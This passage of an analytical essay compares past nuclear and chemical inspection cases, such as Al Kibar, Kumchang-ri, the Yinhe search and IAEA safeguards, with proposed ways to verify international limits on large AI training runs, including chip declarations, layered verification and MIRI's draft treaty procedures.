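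The United States considered using diplomacy and the threat of force to get the reactor dismantled. Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence. By early August 2007, Syria had finished all the work visible in satellite images, so the Americans had to assume that it could start the reactor at any time, though further weeks or months of testing were likely. Israel bombed the building on 6 September, before anyone had loaded fuel. According to the officials, Israel neither sought nor received American approval.

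Syria denied that the building was a reactor and removed equipment from it, often at night or under tarpaulins. On 10 October it blew up what was left of the building. The demolition exposed heavy concrete structures that matched the earlier photographs. After its own investigation, the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

The reactor's purpose remained harder to establish. If the project had continued, Syria would have needed a way to extract the plutonium. Building one would have been strong evidence of a weapons programme, but it would also have brought Syria closer to a bomb. Israel removed that danger by destroying the reactor, but also removed the best chance of learning what Syria planned to do with it.

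Syria did not retaliate. The US government had said little in public for seven months, partly because it feared that publicity would pressure Syria to respond. If Israel had bombed a harmless factory by mistake, that secrecy would have made the mistake harder to discover.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors of a different type. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), the New York Times reported four years later that US intelligence agencies had found a huge underground complex and believed it was the centre of an effort to revive the weapons programme.

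The evidence came largely from satellite photographs, which showed large-scale tunnelling in a mountainside about 25 miles from Yongbyon. Analysts believed that about 15,000 people were building either a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*. That October, a South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea would soon be able to make plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. His evidence included a dam, electrical wiring and elite engineers at the site, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*.

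Others in Washington were much less sure. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998) recorded that no hard information linked the digging to any nuclear facility. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it might have an industrial or military purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department official, drew on his visits to the country to point out that it put many kinds of facility underground. He urged the US government to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

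The suspicion soon led some members of Congress to threaten to stop paying for the fuel oil, which might have ended the 1994 agreement and its freeze on plutonium. North Korea reportedly demanded $300 million to let Americans see the site. In March 1999 it agreed to a visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. US officials insisted that they were not paying for access and that food aid was a separate, humanitarian matter. But about 600,000 tons of food aid, worth about $300 million, reached the country after the inspection, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

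Fourteen Americans visited in May. After an initial tour, they spent two days underground, measuring and filming the tunnels and choosing their own route, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department praised North Korea's "good cooperation", but the team's leader recalled in GBH's *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea* (2019) that he and his colleagues had spent hours in detention at a remote army base.

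The US government concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, finished or unfinished. The tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and badly designed for extracting plutonium, though North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reported that the site was also too early in construction for inspectors to expect nuclear equipment. The visit therefore established that there was no violation at the time, but not what the tunnels had been for. The Americans had negotiated the right to return, and in May 2000 they found the tunnels still empty, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

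Clearing the site did not rule out other secret nuclear work in North Korea. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) reports that in October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a different secret programme, to enrich uranium, and a senior diplomat admitted that it existed.

The false alarm took nine months to resolve and put the 1994 agreement at risk. The food, even if counted as payment, went to a country suffering a famine. Bombing the site would have destroyed empty tunnels and might have started a war in Korea.

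### The search of the *Yinhe*

The United States had made a similar mistake six years before the Kumchang-ri visit. In the summer of 1993, it told China that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Gulf, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. These chemicals can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents, but also have ordinary industrial uses. The Americans had unpublished intelligence reports about the cargo and trusted them enough to keep pressing after China's leaders denied the accusation.

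The US Navy followed the ship, which waited at sea for about three weeks while the governments argued. China eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials opened the containers with American experts present and found neither chemical. China demanded an apology and compensation, but the United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith.

The mistake delayed a cargo, embarrassed the US government and became a lasting grievance in China. If the Navy had seized or sunk the ship, the damage would have been far greater and harder to repair.

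In both cases a visit settled the immediate question with less harm than force would have done. The visits worked because the suspected party let the inspectors in and the accuser accepted what they found. Iraq also admitted inspectors in 2002, and their conclusion about the tubes was correct, but the governments planning the invasion did not change their plans. An inspection can prevent a mistaken attack only if a negative result can change the accuser's mind.

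### What a visitor to a data centre would see

Suspicions about an AI project would be harder to settle with photographs. A reactor has distinctive parts, so photographs of the inside of Al Kibar were very strong evidence of what Syria was building. Similar photographs of a data centre would show rows of computers, cables and cooling equipment, whatever the chips were computing.

Finding an empty hall would clear a suspected data centre, much as finding bare tunnels cleared Kumchang-ri, but finding a hall full of chips would reveal little about what they were for. US officials reasoned by elimination at Al Kibar, but that would not help much here either, because too many innocent uses would remain.

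Delays in inspection would also matter more with an AI project. It took nine months to get American inspectors into Kumchang-ri, and the tunnels were still there when they arrived. In nine months the operators of a data centre could finish training a model, copy it to another country and put the chips to legitimate use.

Analysts may also overreact to earlier surprises, as they did over Iraq. Many outsiders underestimated DeepSeek before January 2025, and an analyst who remembers that may be too quick to assume that the next Chinese company to buy a large number of chips is close to another breakthrough.

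## Declarations, inspections and presumptions that reduce what must be proved

An inspector at a data centre cannot easily tell what its chips are computing, but can count them and check whether the owner has declared them. If the members of an agreement promise to declare every large group of chips, hiding one is a breach whatever the chips were for, so inspectors do not have to prove that the project was dangerous.

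A duty to declare also makes the evidence stronger. Data centers are common, so finding one is hardly a reason for suspicion. Once honest owners have had time to register, few of them should have an unregistered data center, so finding one is a much better reason for suspicion. However, a careless company might fail to register a harmless project, and a dangerous project might comply.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

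For decades, states without nuclear weapons have declared their nuclear material to the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA has checked the declarations. Cochran (2005) explains in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the aim is to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to find out what missing material was for.

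In 1977 an advisory group turned this aim into four numerical goals, which it called provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The IAEA's 2001 glossary of inspection terms lists these values.

| Goal | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Roughly how much material might be enough for one bomb | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |
| Detection time | Longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its detection | One month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if it is still in used reactor fuel, one year for less enriched uranium |
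| Detection probability | Chance of detecting a diversion that has happened | 90% ("high") or 20% ("low") |
| False-alarm probability | Chance that the accounts wrongly suggest missing material | 5% or less |

The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same quantities but defines detection time more loosely, as the time available to detect a step towards a bomb.

In the earlier example of 200 data centres, a 5% false-alarm rate made most alarms false. The IAEA can tolerate that rate because it responds to an alarm by asking questions first. If the operator's records don't match what inspectors find, the operator has a chance to explain the discrepancy. The agency may conclude that material is missing only if nobody can explain it. The agency also treats tampering with its seals, or refusing its inspectors access, as a possible sign of diversion, so a state cannot avoid suspicion by keeping inspectors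 out.

Cochran's main criticism is that inspectors may raise the alarm too late. The IAEA itself estimates that a state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Inspectors who met the one-month goal could still be three weeks late. Cochran finds the estimate realistic, calculating that Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb. Even detection within days would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff would have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council. Cochran adds that limited resources and reluctant governments keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

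Measurement is another problem. Plants that extract plutonium from used fuel typically cannot account for 0.5% to 1% of what passes through them. Cochran estimates that a state with a large plant could divert enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without the IAEA noticing.

All four goals concern material that the state has declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 showed that a state can declare some sites correctly and hide the rest. The IAEA now asks states to accept an "additional protocol", which lets inspectors visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice. But nobody can calculate the chance of finding a plant that may not exist. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022), the agency's presentations suggest it would set targets for how often analysts review a country and inspectors visit it, which measure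 effort rather than success.

The IAEA is therefore careful about what it concludes. In 2024, 137 states had both a full inspection agreement and an additional protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 it could conclude this only about declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

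### The chemical inspections nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also relies on declarations. Its inspectors had made more than 5,500 visits in over 80 countries by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. The society describes routine inspections as cooperative checks on what states have declared.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects a violation may request a challenge inspection at any site on another member's territory. The accused state must make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance" and let inspectors in, although it may protect sensitive information. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the accused. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority of the treaty's Executive Council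 votes to block it.

Yet in the convention's first 24 years no state requested one, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. One reason is that governments had gentler methods that often worked. Trapp, who helped to draft the convention as a technical adviser, lists informal clarification, technical assistance and Council decisions that gave a state a deadline to correct problems. Trapp thinks they worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria's civil war.

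Requesting an inspection is probably also risky for the accuser. It has to name a site, which may reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, as on the *Yinhe*, the accuser is embarrassed, and a guilty state that removed the evidence in time can cite the result to support its denial. The accused may also demand an inspection in return.

Some governments have used force rather than request an inspection. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed several Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one target and argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection might have shown whether that site was a proper target. It would not have guaranteed a verdict, because inspectors only establish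 facts, and judging whether a state has broken the convention is a political decision in which the Council plays the main part. Trapp writes that the Syrian war and the poisoning in Salisbury, England, had by then polarised the convention's governing bodies.

Challenge inspections may still have deterred some violations. The lack of requests doesn't show whether they did, because it could mean either that nobody was cheating or that nobody dared to ask for an inspection.

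### Six layers of checks on AI chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. It gives inspectors two tasks, as with nuclear material: confirming that declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and confirming that nobody is running a large project on undeclared chips.

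They describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, three of which rely on equipment:

- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. This would give inspectors the most detailed view, but they would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.
- Devices on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Owners could add these to existing chips, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.
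- Sensors such as power meters could show roughly how much computing a site had done. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on trusted machines and check that all the declared jobs added up to the total.

The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which all rely on people. States could start these soon, because they need little new technology, but the results depend on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Intelligence work is also more hostile, and other countries find its results harder to check.

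Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But much of the equipment does not exist yet, and they expect that determined states could get around it until researchers make substantial progress.

The case for several layers is that a violator has to defeat all of them. Suppose there are six layers, each of which detects half of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, and their errors are independent. Together they would miss one violation in 64, but 26% of innocent sites would set off at least one alarm. If inspectors acted only when at least two layers raised an alarm, they would still catch 89% of violations and would act against only 3% of innocent sites. These figures would be worse if the layers shared a weakness, for instance if an intelligence agency and a whistleblower programme depended on the same employee.

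Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, much as the IAEA treats denied access as a warning sign. They also point out that verification cannot show whether a rule is good. Inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below a limit that was too high to prevent the danger.

### Limits on training and an assumption about motive

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, give inspectors access to its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A lower ceiling of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than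 10²⁴ calculations.

States would also have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to move these clusters into monitored facilities. After that they would update a register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

The limits on chips and on training reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with too few chips to have to register them would therefore struggle to carry out a forbidden run, so inspectors could concentrate on finding larger clusters.

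Under the draft, if AI development is unauthorised and violates the training limits in Article IV, the parties "shall" assume that it aims at superintelligence. An accuser would have to show how large the training run was and that nobody had approved it, but not what the developers intended. The assumption matters because Article XII, on Protective Actions, covers only activities "aimed at" superintelligence.

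The assumption does not extend to hidden chips. An undeclared cluster violates Article V, on chips, but does not by itself violate Article IV or prove a forbidden aim. The draft is also unclear about a secret run of, say, 10²³ calculations, which would be small enough to be legal but should have been reported by the developer. Nor does the draft specify whether developers could overturn the assumption by proving that their system was harmless.

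### Who decides on an inspection

Article X allows challenge inspections based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Those activities include the early steps the draft prohibits, such as assembling a large undeclared cluster, so the accuser doesn't need evidence that anyone is close to superintelligence.

The earlier version, from *If Anyone Builds It*, has the same thresholds, assumption about motive and phrase about credible information, but the later version changed the vote.

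| Agreement | How the Executive Council decides | Can the accused state block the inspection alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes against it | No |
| Earlier MIRI draft | A majority of 15 members must approve it | No |
| Later MIRI draft | All members must approve it; at first these are the United States and China | Yes, if it sits on the Council |

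Under the later version, the United States and China, the two countries most likely to have a large secret project, could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where power over AI lies, and neither government would readily join an agreement that let smaller states outvote it. They also give both countries other ways to check on each other, including inspectors at declared sites and their own intelligence services. Those inspectors would help least with a suspected undeclared site, because its location has not been disclosed to them.

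### One suspected site, from tip to finding

Suppose a lorry driver tells officials in one member state that he delivered 2,000 H100s to a warehouse in another. He does not have to prove anything, because the draft protects whistleblowers who provide credible information in good faith, even if the information turns out to be mistaken.

The officials pass the address to the agreement's technical body, which holds the register. If the warehouse is registered, the matter may end there. If not, the accusing state can formally raise its concern. The draft sets no standard of evidence for doing so and requires only an "ambiguous situation".

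The host state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It might reply that the driver miscounted, that the chips were being moved elsewhere, or that they were broken and awaiting disposal. Inspectors could check most of these excuses against records. The owner should have given notice before moving the chips, and broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

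If the answer is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. At this stage it needs credible information that the warehouse holds an undeclared cluster. Delivery papers and a satellite image of new cooling equipment might be enough. The accuser doesn't have to know what the chips are computing or who is paying for them. The Council then has to approve the inspection, and Article X sets no deadline for its decision.

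After the Council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Its operators could erase their disks in that time, but they would have trouble removing 250 servers, because officials from other states may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The inspectors, whom both the host and the accuser must have approved, count the chips. If they find more than 16 undeclared chips, the host has broken Article V. This finding takes an afternoon and requires no judgement about danger.

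Showing that somebody also carried out a forbidden run is harder. Software, logs or a finished model might prove it. If the disks are blank, inspectors can calculate only how much computing was possible. In 60 days, 2,000 H100s could perform at most about 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the limit. But the chips might have been used only to answer customers' questions, and the assumption about motive would not apply.

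Responsibility is much easier to assign when each state must keep undeclared clusters off its territory, because the host is then in breach whether its own army or a foreign company built the cluster. If a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three states have failed in their duties. Inspectors would still want to know who gave the orders, because a government that was deceived deserves different treatment from one that was in charge.

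Finally, the Council decides whether there was a violation. It can demand more monitoring, require the host to give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. In the later version, finding a violation also requires consensus, so a guilty Council member could veto a finding against itself.

If the host uses all its allotted time, these steps take about six days, plus however long the Council deliberates. 2,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about 12 days to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so they might well finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. That would matter less than a similar delay in inspecting for plutonium, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run 100 times larger would take the same chips more than three years.

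### When better methods overtake the limits

This safety margin shrinks as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without telling anybody. If the yearly factor were six, the same drop would take about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a sevenfold saving by itself, according to the same estimate.

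Even the nuclear threshold depends on the bomb designer's skill. Cochran argues that good designers need much less than 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb, and that the IAEA should reduce its significant quantities by a factor of about eight. But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI.

The draft would address this by banning research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, testing permitted models for unexpected ability, and letting the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. Keeping them lower for longer would require the Council's agreement. Each reduction would subject more universities and small companies to inspection, and Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring ordinary consumer computers might be neither possible nor desirable.

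Declarations are also little help against research that fits on one or two servers, since nobody has to register so few. For such research, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and a list of approved techniques for larger runs. A project that never needed a larger run could escape all the rules on chips.

### States that never promised anything

An undeclared data centre proves much less in a country outside the agreement, because that country never promised to declare it. The Council can ask such a country for information but cannot require it to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues would mainly try to stop non-members from getting chips, and would encourage members to spy on them. Restricting the supply of chips is more promising for AI than similar restrictions are for many other technologies, because few companies make advanced chips, but it does nothing about chips that a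 country already owns.

Some governments might cooperate with an AI agreement without joining it. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

More troublingly, the draft appears to let members apply the assumption about motive to non-members too. A country that never accepted the 10²⁴ limit could exceed it for commercial reasons, and members could treat this as an attempt to build superintelligence. Such an assumption is fair because countries agree to it in advance, and a non-member would not have done so.

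### Owners who forget to register

Some owners would break the rules by accident. Suppose 10,000 owners have clusters to declare, 1% of them forget or misunderstand, and another ten hide theirs deliberately. There would be 110 undeclared clusters, only 9% of them hidden deliberately.

A reminder would separate careless owners from cheats quite well. If 95 of the 100 careless owners registered within a week and none of the cheats did, two-thirds of the clusters still undeclared would be deliberately hidden. A cheat who registered after the reminder would come under monitoring, which is the rule's purpose. The chemical inspectorate's experience supports this approach, since offers of help and deadlines brought many states into compliance without anyone accusing them of making weapons.

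The reminder works only if owners can register late safely. If they expected severe punishment for an honest mistake, some would keep quiet and then look like cheats.

### Inspectors who might be spies

Under the IAEA's "managed access" procedure, a state can shield commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still resolve the question that brought them. A state that is wrongly suspected can therefore accept inspection without exposing those secrets, which makes an outright refusal more suspicious.

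MIRI's draft has some protections of its own. Inspectors may not take data away from a training site, both sides must approve the members of a challenge team, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But while the earlier version would have kept information about declared training runs inside the inspectorate unless it found a violation, the later one has the technical body pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Japanese developer would have to trust both governments, each of which has domestic AI companies it might favour.

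Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider this risk acceptable if it helps prevent superintelligence. The list of approved techniques would also leave developers with fewer secret methods to protect in large training runs, though their data would still be valuable. Baker and colleagues hope to reduce the risk further with devices, examined by both sides, that would confirm that a run followed the rules without revealing the code. Until such devices work, the countries with the most to hide would have to either expose their secrets or refuse an inspection that might have cleared them.
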